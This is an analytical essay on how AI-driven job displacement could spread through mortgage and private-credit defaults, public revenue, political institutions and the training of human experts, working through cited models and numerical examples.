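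Chen's *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* gives a formula for the first link. If r is a borrower's income divided by debt payments and σ measures how much that income varies, the yearly probability of default is Φ(−ln r/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With r at 1.5 and σ at 0.20, the probability is 2.1 per cent. A lasting pay cut of 20 per cent raises it to 18 per cent, and a cut of 30 per cent raises it to 40 per cent. If pay instead becomes less certain, with σ rising to 0.30 and average pay staying the same, the probability is about 9 per cent.

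Chen describes this person as a representative prime borrower, but at r = 1.5, debt payments take two-thirds of income, which few mortgage lenders would accept. For someone who spends 40 per cent of income on debt, the same formula gives a default probability of 0.3 per cent after a 30 per cent pay cut and about 13 per cent if pay halves. The laid-off product manager in Citrini's scenario, who loses three-quarters of her pay, would almost certainly default. Lenders therefore face less risk from small pay cuts for everyone than from the same total loss of wages concentrated on a few people.

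The formula leaves out the balancing forces at this link, which are savings, a partner's wage and unemployment benefits. They mostly give the borrower time to find work. Six months of savings are enough if the borrower finds a similar job within five months. Falling prices help less here than in the demand loop because the mortgage payment doesn't fall with them, though cheaper food does leave more money to pay it.

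A default doesn't always cost the lender much, because the lender can sell the house. Suppose a buyer pays 400,000 dollars for a home with a 20 per cent deposit, then defaults early in the loan. If prices fall by 10 per cent, the sale still covers the loan of 320,000 dollars. If they fall by 30 per cent, the lender loses 40,000 dollars, plus the cost of the sale. This protection is weakest when many people in one city lose their jobs and have to sell at the same time. Chen cites Houston, where prices fell by 30 per cent in the 1980s after an energy bust, and Detroit, where they fell by 40 per cent as carmaking collapsed. Neither collapse caused a national mortgage crisis. To cause one, AI-related job losses would have to be spread across many more cities, or investors across the country would have to hold the loans.

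### From lenders' losses to job cuts

Bank capital is the main balancing force at the next link, from defaults to reduced lending. Suppose a bank has 100 in loans, funded by 90 in deposits and 10 in capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses first. Defaults cost it 2, leaving 98 in loans and 8 in capital. If the bank must hold capital equal to 10 per cent of its loans and can't raise more, it has to cut its loans by a further 18, to 80. If the requirement is 8 per cent, it doesn't have to cut them any further.

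Spare capital therefore has a large effect on the loop gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that households lose 10 billion dollars in pay and their banks lose 1 billion as a result. Banks with no spare capital cut lending by 9 billion. If a fifth of that money would have paid wages, households lose another 1.8 billion in pay, so the gain is 0.18. With enough spare capital, the gain is close to zero. So the same job losses could do little damage in one year and much more in the next, after earlier losses have used up the banks' spare capital.

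Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) describe the general form of this loop in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, a report written for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system as a whole. In a downturn, falling asset prices reduce the value of collateral and bank capital, credit shrinks, and indebted investors and firms all try to reduce their debts at once. The report also includes the first link, in which AI changes the labour market and leaves borrowers less able to service their debts, but describes such changes as "highly speculative now".

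Most of the report covers AI used inside finance, and two of the risks it describes could strengthen the credit loop. Lenders that rely on similar models may turn away the same borrowers at the same time. Models trained on past data may also misjudge events missing from that data. If well-paid professionals have rarely lost their incomes for long, a credit model will probably rate them as safe until after they start to default.

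Regulators can require banks to build up capital in good years and can limit how much a household borrows relative to its income. These tools apply mainly to banks, and the EU was still developing its equivalent framework for other lenders when Cecchetti and colleagues wrote.

Central banks can also cut interest rates, which reduces payments on variable-rate loans, supports house prices and makes refinancing cheaper. But a central bank worried about inflation may be unwilling to cut. The US Federal Reserve raised rates in September 2026, according to *Riskkapitalets skuldmur*, an article on the Swedish business site Realtid. An AI investment boom could make cuts less likely by keeping total spending high while displaced workers fall behind on their loans.

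Higher rates raise employers' interest costs when they have to refinance their loans. A company with 500 million dollars of debt pays 30 million a year in interest at 6 per cent and 45 million at 9 per cent. The extra 15 million would employ 100 people at a cost of 150,000 dollars each. The pressure to cut jobs would ease if the company's owners put in more money or its lenders gave it more time. Expensive credit also slows the construction of data centres, which could keep AI prices higher and make automation less attractive, but this does little for people who lose their jobs through ordinary layoffs.

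### Chen's stress test

Chen places the credit link in a model of the whole economy and calls it a stress test, meaning that it explores the consequences of harsh assumptions without predicting that they will hold. The model contains a demand loop like L1, which new kinds of work counteract. It has three possible regimes. In the first, new work keeps up with displacement and the labour share holds. In the second, displacement runs ahead for a while and then fades, leaving the labour share lower but stable. In the third, the explosive regime, each fall in the labour share speeds up the next one.

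The March 2026 text states a condition for where the explosive regime begins, but its proof doesn't establish that condition. The proof uses an eigenvalue, a number that shows whether a small disturbance grows or dies away. In a continuous-time model like this one, a negative eigenvalue means the disturbance dies away. The printed eigenvalue becomes more negative as displacement gets stronger, which should make the economy more stable, yet under the stated condition strong displacement makes it unstable. The cause may be only a wrong sign, and the condition could still be right.

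The simulations can't replace the proof, because Chen chose one of their settings to produce a change of regime. Chen set the rate at which new work appears so that it roughly balances displacement when AI capability grows by 5 per cent a year and falls behind at 20 per cent. The labour share in the model then declines slowly at 5 per cent and steeply at 20 per cent. This is legitimate in a stress test, but it can't show where the danger point lies in a real economy.

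Chen also gives a formal version of "Ghost GDP", based on the velocity of money, which is GDP divided by the money supply. In this version, velocity falls when income moves from workers to owners, who spend less of it. Chen cites a 36 per cent fall in US velocity since 1997 as evidence. But the labour share has fallen by only about 19 per cent since 1960, and in Chen's formula that decline would reduce velocity by about 15 per cent. Velocity also falls whenever the money supply grows faster than GDP, so the 36 per cent fall is weak evidence about wages.

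The argument about high earners doesn't depend on the disputed proof. The top fifth of US households by income account for 47 to 65 per cent of consumption, depending on the survey, and they often do the kind of work AI is best at. Chen calculates that a 10 per cent fall in their income would cut total consumption by 4.7 to 6.5 per cent. For comparison, consumption fell by 5 per cent in the 2007–09 recession. The calculation assumes that these households would cut their spending by the same percentage as their income. If they used savings to halve the cut, total consumption would fall by 2.4 to 3.3 per cent.

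With no policy response, the simulations produce these losses over ten years:

| Yearly growth in AI capability | Fall in consumption |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5–12% |
| 40% | 15–30% |

Chen compares the first row with 2007–09, but the fall in that period took about eighteen months. A 12 per cent fall spread over ten years averages about 1.3 per cent a year. Banks can use their yearly profits to cover gradual losses more easily than sudden ones, though a slow decline caused by permanent displacement might not reverse.

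The size of the losses also depends on how much owners spend. In Chen's equation, the shares of extra income that workers and owners spend must add up to one. Workers spend 85 cents of each extra dollar, so owners can spend only 15, although Chen cites estimates of 30 to 40 cents for owners. Moving a dollar from wages to profits therefore reduces spending by 70 cents in the model. If owners spent 35 cents, it would reduce spending by 50 cents. Chen acknowledges that using the lower figure makes the test harsher.

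Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with different combinations of assumptions. The typical result was benign because new work absorbed the displacement, but about 14 per cent of the runs produced a demand shortfall of more than 30 per cent. Chen compares this share with the chance of a major financial crisis in a given decade, but it depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the assumptions, so it isn't a probability in that sense.

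If the proof fails, the claimed threshold for runaway displacement fails too, but the default formula and the dependence on high earners remain. These are enough to show how a large, concentrated loss of professional incomes could hurt lenders, but not how large the losses would be. Chen's figures of $2.5 trillion for private credit worldwide and $13 trillion for US mortgages are the sizes of those markets, not estimates of losses.

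### Loans to software companies

Private credit consists of loans from investment funds, usually to companies that are too small or too indebted to sell bonds easily. Private equity firms own many of these companies. About a third of US private credit loans in recent years went to software companies, according to a hedge fund manager in The Business Times' *Hedge funds flag growing private credit risks amid rising rates* (2026). AI threatens some of these software companies directly. Many charge per user, so a customer that halves its staff needs half as many licences. AI may also make it easier for customers to build their own tools.

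Credit seems to have tightened for software companies but still to be available in general. Vukelj (2026) reports in *Private Credit* that deals to lend directly to software companies owned by private equity are declining, with a few exceptions. KSL's *Private credit roundup* reports that direct lending to companies of all kinds fell by 28 per cent in the third quarter of 2026 from a year earlier, to about 50 billion dollars, but that direct-lending funds raised 129 billion dollars in the first nine months of the year, 35 per cent more than a year before. Some borrowers found another lender. In the third quarter, companies moved 16.4 billion dollars of direct loans to the syndicated market, where banks arrange loans for groups of investors, and only 2.6 billion went the other way.

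Refinancing will get harder in the next few years. Realtid, citing the data firm PitchBook, reports that about 300 billion dollars of low-rated loans to companies owned by private equity fall due in 2028 and 2029. Software companies owe about a third of it. Many of these loans date from 2021, when interest rates were close to zero, so they would be a problem even without AI. Borrowers normally refinance 18 to 24 months early, so some of the pressure has already arrived.

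Some owners are trying to give their companies more time to repay debt. The private equity firm Clearlake put $175 million into symplr, a healthcare software company, and lenders extended the company's loans to 2030–31. An extension like this works if the company only needs interest rates to fall, but if it has permanently lost customers to AI, the extension postpones the lenders' loss and may make it larger.

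Defaults in private credit nearly doubled in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from the investment bank Houlihan Lokey cited in *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress* (Noto, 2026). Most of the increase came from broken covenants, which are conditions attached to a loan, such as a limit on debt relative to earnings. A borrower can break a covenant and still make every payment. Healthcare companies were the worst affected, which doesn't fit with AI's damage to software companies being the main cause. Higher interest rates explain the increase at least as well.

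Even clear evidence of AI-related defaults among software companies would support only part of the loop. It wouldn't show that displaced workers had stopped paying their debts, because these companies would be defaulting after losing customers to a better or cheaper product. Their lenders' losses could still lead to job cuts elsewhere.

### Household arrears

There is little evidence so far for the first link, from lost wages to missed payments. 樊 (2026), in *美联储重磅报告*, an article for the Chinese financial outlet Yicai, summarises the Federal Reserve's November 2026 report on financial stability. According to the report, household debt is below its historical median relative to GDP, households' ability to repay remains solid, and most homeowners have substantial home equity. Banks' capital is close to record levels. The main balancing forces at the first two links are therefore mostly in place.

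Arrears on car loans are an exception and remain well above their historical median. They show that some households are struggling, but not whether AI has contributed. As a more specific test, Chen suggests tracking mortgages in technology centres that are at least 90 days overdue, among borrowers with credit scores above 780. The national average could hide an increase in this group.

Evidence that AI has reduced pay is also weak. Chen compares 22 broad groups of US occupations and finds that wages grew more slowly between 2019 and 2023 in the groups more exposed to AI. Much of that gap already existed between 2015 and 2019, before the current AI tools. The additional slowdown after 2019 isn't statistically significant.

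The weaknesses the Fed's report identifies are mostly outside the banks. 樊 notes that some credit funds still limit withdrawals and that hedge funds' borrowing is at its highest since the data began in 2013. Insurers are exposed too. Chen estimates that US life insurers held 600 to 800 billion dollars in private credit and other alternative assets in 2024. DLA Piper's *Private Credit Pulse* (2026) cites a September 2026 survey in which 58 per cent of 138 market participants expected insurers to gain share faster than any other type of lender to investment funds.

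### If AI investment disappoints

The Fed's report also includes a survey in which 87 per cent of respondents named AI as a risk to the financial system, up from 50 per cent in the spring. The survey had only 23 respondents, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026), so 87 per cent is about 20 people. Schroeder's *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (2026) lists cyberattacks, complicated financing and disappointing AI profits among their worries. The worry that AI will earn too little is nearly the opposite of the danger in L2.

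Much more money now depends on those profits. By October 2026, companies had issued 680 billion dollars of debt that year for data centres and other advanced computing, about five times the total for 2023. Schroeder reports that leases, guarantees and debt together could exceed 3 trillion dollars. The largest US banks have close to 1 trillion dollars of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, utilities and related borrowers, according to Mint. Some chip makers and cloud companies also invest in smaller AI firms that buy chips or computing power from them, so trouble at one firm could quickly spread to another.

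CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, has about 50 billion dollars of debt. In October 2026 some of its bonds yielded 15 to 16 per cent, and insuring its debt against default cost about 12 per cent of the insured amount a year, according to KSL. Investors clearly doubted CoreWeave would repay everything. Their doubts don't show that AI is failing to replace workers, because a company can borrow too much even when it is building something useful.

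An investment bust and a wave of displacement could both end in tight credit and job cuts. A government looking only at defaults and unemployment could easily confuse them, but they call for different responses:

| | AI displaces workers and businesses | AI investment disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| First borrowers in trouble | Software companies; laid-off professionals with mortgages | Data-centre operators; AI companies and their suppliers |
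| Firms' use of AI | Rises quickly | Falls short of investors' plans |
| Outlook for older software companies | Gets worse | May improve |
| Effect of slower AI adoption | Gives workers and lenders time to adjust | Adds to the losses |
| Main need | Replace lost incomes and write down debts that borrowers can no longer repay | Absorb investors' losses and keep credit flowing to sound borrowers |

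Both could also happen together. The Fed compares the current boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, when companies built more networks than they could pay for, although internet use kept growing. AI could likewise displace many workers while competition keeps its price too low to repay the cost of the data centres. Lenders to software companies and lenders to data centres would then lose money at once, and some funds lend to both. Slower adoption would help the software companies but hurt the data centres.

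## How public revenue and political capacity could weaken

A government can help people who lose their pay and banks that lose money on loans as long as it can raise or borrow the money and has enough political support to spend it. Humayoon's L3, institutional erosion, describes how a country could lose both the money and the support as lower wages bring in less tax, public services get worse, and voters give up on reform. Simple arithmetic can test much of the claim about revenue, but the claim about voters is harder to test, and there is much less evidence for it.

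### Less tax from the same output

Suppose an economy produces 100, of which workers receive 60 and owners of capital 40. The government taxes labour income at 30 per cent and capital income at 15 per cent, so it collects 18 + 6 = 24. AI then lowers the labour share from 60 to 50 per cent. If output stays at 100, revenue falls to 15 + 7.5 = 22.5. Output would have to grow by about 6.7 per cent to bring revenue back to 24.

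| | Output | Wages | Capital income | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 60 | 40 | 24 |
| Labour share falls, output unchanged | 100 | 50 | 50 | 22.5 |
| Labour share falls, output grows 6.7% | 106.7 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 24 |
| Labour share falls, output grows 20% | 120 | 60 | 60 | 27 |
| Labour share falls, output shrinks 5% | 95 | 47.5 | 47.5 | 21.4 |

Revenue recovers well before wages do. If output grows by 10 per cent, for example, the government collects more than it did before AI (24.75), while workers earn 5 less (55).

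With output unchanged, wages in the example fall by 16.7 per cent but revenue falls by only 6.25 per cent. This weakens the case for Humayoon's redistribution paradox, the claim that the taxes needed for support shrink just when people need support. In a comment on *Systemic Erosion in Advanced Economies*, he says that fiscal capacity contracts "at the same rate" as labour income, but that would happen only if the government taxed nothing but wages and what workers buy with them. The paradox fits the last row better, where weak demand also reduces output. The same problem occurs in every recession, since revenue falls as benefit claims rise, and governments usually borrow to get through it.

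In the same example, with output unchanged, raising the capital tax from 15 to 18 per cent would restore revenue to 24. Giving workers back half of the 10 they have lost would cost another 5 and raise the capital tax to 28 per cent, still below the 30 per cent that workers pay. There is enough income to fund this support, but the tax would be difficult to collect.

If AI adds 1 per cent a year to output, revenue takes about six and a half years to recover from a sudden fall in the labour share. Even if output never grew, borrowing the missing 1.5 per cent of output every year for ten years would add about 15 per cent of output to public debt, plus interest. At a rate of 4 per cent, that debt would cost 0.6 per cent of output a year. A government with low debt could carry this fairly easily. But if a government had just rescued its banks in a credit crisis, investors might doubt its tax base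 and want a higher rate, which could make a modest loss of revenue a serious problem.

### How much governments depend on wages

The tax rates in the example are invented, but real ones have a similar gap. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) estimates average EU tax rates of 37.0 per cent on labour income and 19.6 per cent on capital income, using 2023 data. At those rates, labour taxes raise about 19 per cent of value added (output minus the inputs that producers buy from one another) and capital taxes raise about 9 per cent.

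*The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) reports that payroll taxes supply about 36 per cent of US federal tax revenue and individual income taxes about 49 per cent. It estimates that labour contributes about three quarters of federal revenue. That figure appears to include tax on retirement income, so the share that depends on current wages is probably smaller.

*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), the working paper behind that article, also derives the most that a government could collect from labour taxes. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when taxes rise, the maximum share of output is s/(1 + εs). With ε at 0.5, for illustration, the ceiling is 46 per cent of output at a labour share of 60 per cent, 40 at a share of 50, and 18 at a share of 20. It approaches zero as the labour share does. Since EU governments now collect about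 19 per cent, the ceiling would matter only after an enormous fall in the labour share. The gap between the two tax rates would be the problem well before then.

### Taxing income after it leaves wages

A government can still tax income that has shifted to capital, provided the capital stays in the country. In the example, the government raises its capital tax from 15 to 18 per cent to collect an extra 1.5. If a tenth of the taxable capital income then moves abroad, it collects only 0.6 more. If a sixth moves, it collects nothing more, and the country may also have lost investment and jobs.

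How much capital would leave depends on what kind it is. A company can move a patent to a foreign subsidiary with some paperwork, but it can't move land or a power station. Korinek and Lockwood also distinguish the normal return on capital, which is what investors need to make an investment worthwhile, from rents, which are anything above that. Taxing rents doesn't discourage investment the way taxing the normal return does, because the investment would still be worthwhile. Land, radio spectrum, unique datasets and AI companies with few competitors can all earn rents. Rents are hard to identify in practice, though, because a very high profit may only be the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

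Korinek and Lockwood favour taxing consumption as labour income declines. A 25 per cent tax on everything people buy takes a fifth of their spending money, whether it came from a salary or from shares, and leaves the return on saving unchanged. They estimate roughly that a consumption tax of 37.5 per cent could replace all US taxes, at every level of government.

Taxing consumption is a good answer to a shift of income from workers to owners, but a weaker answer to a slump, because Korinek and Lockwood's model assumes that the economy sells everything it can produce. In a slump, people buy less, so a consumption tax brings in less, and raising it would discourage spending further. An owner who reinvests profits also pays no consumption tax on them until they're spent, perhaps decades later, and the government may have to borrow in the meantime. Very high rates would encourage people to buy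 off the books or do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood accept this and see a supporting role for capital taxes if it limits how far consumption can be taxed.

They also consider a hypothetical later stage in which AI systems run companies themselves and reinvest almost everything they earn. People would then consume only a small part of output, so a consumption tax would miss most of the economy. In a simple model of that stage, the best yearly tax rate on AI-owned capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly put at around 4 per cent. The result is mainly useful for showing that the right tax base could change more than once.

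Tax systems have changed this much before. Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, lists the modern personal income tax in the early 20th century, wider estate and wealth taxes in the middle of the century, and the value added tax (VAT) in its second half. Each followed a major economic change, sometimes belatedly. This history suggests that public revenue need not decline along with the old tax base. But these changes came decades apart, and Humayoon's argument is about governments losing revenue faster than they can replace it.

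### When automation strains public services

Bastani and colleagues model public spending as well as revenue in an economy with two sectors. The market sector sells to customers, and the public-service sector uses taxes to provide services such as health care and education. In each sector, machines do some tasks and people do the rest. Machines initially do about 54 per cent of tasks in the market sector and 22 per cent in public services, which they infer from each sector's labour share. AI raises both shares of automated tasks. In the model, automating a task initially saves 20 per cent of its cost, and everyone who loses a task to a machine finds another at the going wage.

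In the main scenario for the EU, automation spreads to another 5 per cent of market tasks and 2.5 per cent of public-service tasks. That is a large change, since the global corporate labour share fell by about 5 percentage points between 1975 and 2012. The economy grows by 12 per cent, wages by 2.8 per cent and capital income by 23 per cent. Combined revenue from labour and capital taxes rises by about 9 per cent. This is the opposite of the redistribution paradox, but revenue still grows more slowly than output.

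Whether the budget deficit then grows depends mostly on what the government does with public services. If they grow in line with what people want as incomes rise, the deficit increases by 0.87 per cent of value added. If the government provides exactly as many school places and operations as before, it falls by 1.54 per cent. The authors also vary who supplies the extra capital:

| Source of capital | Change in deficit if services follow demand | Change in deficit if services stay fixed |
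|---|---|---|
| Residents supply all that firms want | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| The capital stock can't grow | +0.47 | −0.34 |
| Foreigners supply the new capital and pay tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners supply the new capital and pay tax where firms use it | +0.8 | +0.2 |

*Changes are in percentage points of value added.*

In the main scenario, nearly all of the 0.87-point increase comes from income moving to capital, which governments tax less. Less than 0.1 points comes from Baumol's cost disease, in which hospitals and schools have to pay nurses and teachers more when wages rise in the rest of the economy, even if their own productivity has hardly changed. The total increase is about two-thirds as large as the extra cost of ageing that the European Commission projects for 2022–2070.

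With growth, the government could provide 7.3 per cent more services without increasing the deficit, but people would want 11.3 per cent more. This gap limits the hopeful loop in *AI and the Economy* (2026), in which AI raises output, higher output brings in more revenue, and better public services raise output again. The first two steps happen in Bastani and colleagues' model, but at current tax rates the extra revenue doesn't pay for all the services people want. Their model leaves out the third step. If better schools or roads raised output substantially, that would help the budget.

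Letting cash benefits grow more slowly than the economy could also close the gap. EU governments spend 17.6 per cent of value added on pensions and other cash benefits. In the main scenario, that share falls by 1.5 percentage points if benefits rise only with wages, and by 2.0 points if they rise only with prices. Either saving would exceed the 0.87-point increase in the deficit, but the incomes of pensioners and other claimants would fall behind those of people whose income comes from capital.

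In L3, a government short of money also automates its own services, which reduces wages and revenue again. The model gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose only the market sector automates at first, which increases the deficit by 0.83 points, and the government responds by automating just as many of its own tasks. If services follow demand, the deficit grows by another 0.09 points, a gain of about 0.1, so this part of the loop would die out quickly. If services stay fixed, automating them reduces the deficit, and the loop is balancing.

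In all these results, Bastani and colleagues assume that everyone stays employed. They say their results probably understate the strain on public finances, because unemployed people pay less tax and claim more benefits. They also leave out interest on public debt and describe their scenarios as illustrations, not forecasts.

The results differ a lot between countries, mainly because their tax systems differ. In Slovakia, where the tax rate on labour is 29 points higher than on capital, the deficit grows by 1.43 points if services follow demand. In Luxembourg, where the gap is about 7 points, it grows by 0.41. This only partly matches Humayoon's map of Europe, which puts Germany, France and the Netherlands in one group with institutional erosion among its main risks, and Italy and Greece in a more vulnerable group. Italy and Greece do have some of the largest increases, but the Netherlands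 has one of the smallest because its tax rates on labour and capital are close. Greece's rank is uncertain because it has many self-employed people, and counting two-thirds of their income as labour income moves it from second to twenty-third out of 27.

### When the AI belongs to someone else

The deficit rises most, by 2.9 points, when foreigners supply all the new capital and pay tax on it in their own countries. Residents' incomes then grow only through wages, and the profits leave the country before its government can tax them or the spending they fund. The 2.9 figure should be treated with caution because it assumes that all other government spending keeps pace with domestic output, which in this case grows much faster than residents' incomes. The gap between 2.9 and 0.8 still shows how much the deficit depends on whether governments can tax profits where firms use the AI.

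Humayoon's global dependency loop (L4) is about countries in this position. The drain on foreign currency reserves he describes is most dangerous for a country that defends a fixed exchange rate or has large debts in foreign currency. The euro floats, so in Europe higher payments abroad would more likely lead to a weaker currency and lost tax revenue.

In his comment, Humayoon puts the foreign share of the EU's cloud infrastructure at roughly 70 per cent, without naming a source. A high share doesn't by itself make customers dependent, because they may be able to switch suppliers. A hospital that can move its records to another company in a month can bargain over price even if every available company is American. If moving takes three years and the supplier controls the software that schedules operations, the hospital will probably pay what the supplier asks.

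A government in that position has fewer ways to correct other problems. If it taxes the supplier's local profits, the supplier may be able to pass the tax on through higher prices. Bastani and colleagues don't model that response, so the two figures for taxing profits where firms use the AI may be too low. If the government wants to slow automation or impose new safety duties, the supplier can threaten to launch its products elsewhere first.

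But the dependence is mutual, because AI companies want access to a large market. Humayoon accepts that EU laws on AI and data protection reduce the risk, but not that they remove it. Korinek and Lockwood point out that governments could also use VAT to tax AI services for consumers, wherever the seller is based. That wouldn't recover the profits that foreign owners spend in their own countries, and small countries would have much less bargaining power than the EU as a whole. Korinek and Lockwood therefore also call for countries to coordinate their taxes on digital services, which would make it harder for companies to play one government off against another.

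### A state that needs its citizens less

Holding services to 7.3 per cent growth, raising taxes on capital and letting pensions fall behind are all political choices. Some writers worry that ordinary people would have less influence over these choices as AI took over their work. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions through many small steps, without any AI system seizing power. They find the same concern in a category of risk that Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described earlier, in which competition pushes institutions to automate internally and to deal with other automated institutions because it's faster.

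*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the amount of text it processes, summarises the argument that states respond to people largely because people's work drives the economy. Workers can strike, taxpayers can resist, and officials can refuse orders. If AI does most of the work and its owners pay most of the tax, a government loses less by ignoring everyone else.

In the tax example, workers initially pay 18 of the 24 that the government collects, or 75 per cent of revenue. When the labour share falls to 50 per cent, they pay 67 per cent. If the government then raises the capital tax to 28 per cent to support people who have lost income, workers pay only 52 per cent. Solving the revenue problem this way therefore makes the state less dependent on workers' taxes. A consumption tax only partly avoids this, since many people might pay it with money the government had given them.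 Even so, a government that gets half its revenue from workers can't ignore them. At the original tax rates, workers would pay less than a fifth of revenue only when the labour share was close to 10 per cent.

*Position* compares this future with states that live on oil income. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty because their governments have no incentive to look after them. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where average incomes are fairly high and the state spends heavily from oil income on public jobs and services. But their citizens have little say in who governs, so the comparison suggests that people could receive generous support and still have little power, and that the support would depend on the goodwill of rulers. Norway is a counterexample, because it has kept a strong democracy and high public spending since it found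 oil. Its democracy was already well established by then, as democracy is in many of the countries now adopting AI.

### Economic power and the rules meant to limit it

Companies that profit from automation have a reason to oppose taxes on it, and higher profits give them more money to do so. They can pay for lobbyists and campaigns, threaten to invest elsewhere, or supply the technical advice that lawmakers lack. In Humayoon's account, cognitive stratification and institutional distraction are linked in this way, and public debate turns to safety frameworks and retraining instead of redistribution.

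For this loop to be strongly reinforcing, political spending has to reliably win favourable policy, and that policy has to bring in more money. Both happen fairly often in particular industries, but businesses want different things. Retailers and landlords need customers with incomes, and banks need borrowers who can repay. If the demand externality is as large as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas believe, many firms would gain from a rule that slowed everyone's automation. They may still lobby less effectively than AI companies, because a small group with a lot at stake is usually easier to organise than a large one whose members each have little at stake.

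Automation inside government could also weaken the link between citizens and politicians. *The Chancellor Trap* (2026) argues that ministers may keep their formal powers while software determines which problems they hear about. Its example is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that automatically demanded repayments from welfare recipients, who owed the money unless they could prove the debt was wrong. According to *The Chancellor Trap*, complaints would have overwhelmed an office of human clerks much sooner. Nobody can check that claim, and Robodebt used crude averages of people's income rather than modern AI, but the scheme did run for years before the government stopped it.

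*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) describes how such a failure could reinforce itself. Citizens who can't get officials to listen give up or resist in scattered ways. Officials treat the resistance as disruption and become more defensive, so they listen to even fewer people. Citizens might also use their own AI systems to deal with the state or avoid it. These tools could also have a balancing effect, since a person who receives a wrong demand for money can now get help writing an appeal in minutes, and thousands of good appeals are harder to ignore than as many phone calls.

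### Elections, courts and backlash

The most direct reply is that elected governments need votes, and workers displaced by AI can still vote. People can lose their economic usefulness without losing political influence. Most pensioners have stopped working, yet politicians in many countries hesitate to cut their benefits because pensioners vote in large numbers. Displaced workers might lack some of pensioners' advantages, though, since pensioners can say that they have already paid for their benefits, and nearly everyone expects to become one.

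Courts can also restrain a government that voters haven't yet removed. In 2019 the Australian government conceded in a federal court case that a Robodebt demand was unlawful. A Royal Commission, a type of public inquiry, followed in 2022 after an election brought in a new government. The courts and the election both worked, but by then people had paid debts they didn't owe.

A backlash against AI could come sooner. If job losses become visible and many voters blame AI, politicians have a reason to tax or slow it, which makes public anger a balancing force. But voters may instead blame immigrants or foreign competitors, and when companies simply don't create new jobs, there are no laid-off workers to get angry. Whether anger over jobs or poor services leads to reform probably depends on whether people still trust a party or institution to do better.

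A different kind of reply is that the argument for gradual disempowerment skips some steps. A state may need its citizens less and still have constitutional limits, officials with careers to protect and politicians who want to win the next election. Proponents still have to explain how those restraints would fail, in what order and at what level of automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two gradual scenarios that include the one by Kulveit and colleagues, notes that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A financial bust or a political backlash could interrupt that progress, and both become more likely if AI causes serious economic harm. The missing steps don't refute the argument, since institutions have sometimes decayed in ways that nobody had worked out beforehand, but without them nobody can yet say how likely gradual disempowerment is or which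 early signs would show that it had begun.

### Proposals to tax AI

Early evidence from US politics is mixed. Politicians are already looking for ways to tax the gains from AI, while wages still supply most federal revenue. The Tax Foundation, a tax policy think tank, describes two senators' plans. Senator Kelly's AI for America plan would create an "AI Horizon Fund" with money from the industry, possibly through a tax on AI companies' profits or revenues. Senator Sanders's report proposes ending full tax deductions for equipment investment and adding excise taxes on technology that automates work. But these are proposals, and Kelly's doesn't specify the tax. The Tax Foundation calls Sanders's policies punitive, so he would face organised opposition and the practical problem of deciding which machines automate work.

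Sanders's report also cites the economist Daron Acemoglu for the view that the tax code already favours automation. If that is right, the bias existed before today's AI companies had much influence, which weakens the case for blaming it on their lobbying. It also means that the companies can keep this advantage by blocking changes to the tax code, which is usually easier than passing a new law.

The Tax Foundation reports that Korinek and Lockwood advocated taxes on several AI products, including robots, at the AI company Anthropic's symposium on policy responses to AI. In their own papers, however, they advise against taxing robots or computing hardware for now, because that would discourage investment. They do favour taxing AI services that consumers buy. Korinek is an unpaid member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, but according to an editor's note on their article, the company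 had no input into the analysis.

An AI company that helps researchers discuss how to tax its products has an interest in which taxes they recommend, even if it doesn't appear to be trying to prevent such taxes. A tax on consumer services would largely spare its data centres and business customers, while a tax on computing hardware would raise its costs directly. Korinek and Lockwood's preference follows from standard tax theory and may well be right. A finance ministry needs enough tax economists of its own to check whether it is right, and to notice if that changes as AI develops.

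## How automation could thin out the people able to correct it

A tax economist who can spot a mistake in an AI-generated revenue forecast probably spent years making such forecasts herself. If AI now makes them, the finance ministry still has its senior economists, but the junior ones get less of the practice they need to take over. Expertise is a corrective resource, and governments and lenders need it to use most of the others well. Humayoon touches on its loss in L6, where entry-level jobs disappear.

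### A slow decline

Suppose a profession has 1,000 experts. Each year 5 per cent of them retire and 50 newly trained people replace them. Training takes five years. If employers halve their junior hiring, the number of experts doesn't change at first, because trainees hired earlier are still qualifying. From the sixth year, only 25 people qualify each year, and the number of experts falls towards 500, the level at which 25 would also retire each year.

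| Years since employers halved junior hiring | Experts |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 887 |
| 15 | 799 |
| 25 | 679 |
| Eventually | 500 |

In the sixth year the profession loses only 25 people, which employers could easily mistake for an ordinary shortage. If they notice after ten years and go back to hiring 50 trainees a year, the number of experts still falls to 799 before the first of those trainees qualify. Ten years after that, it has recovered only to 880. Employers could catch up faster by hiring 100 a year, but about 800 experts would then have to train 500 people at once, when 1,000 experts used to train 250.

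AI could also reduce the stock without reducing hiring. Experts may lose skills they no longer use, and trainees may never form them because AI did the practice work. These effects multiply, as some invented rates show:

| Change | Experts eventually |
|---|---|
| Employers hire half as many trainees | 500 |
| Each year 2% of experts lose their skills, besides the 5% who retire | 714 |
| A fifth of trainees never reach expert standard | 800 |
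| All of these together | 286 |

A shortage of experts raises their pay, which counters the decline by attracting trainees and persuading some experts to retire later. If only 4 per cent retired each year, the number of experts would settle at 625 after the cut in hiring. The profession may also need fewer people, since 500 experts with AI might do the ordinary work of 1,000. But too few might remain to handle the cases AI gets wrong, especially if it gets many wrong at the same time.

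### Why a firm might leave training to others

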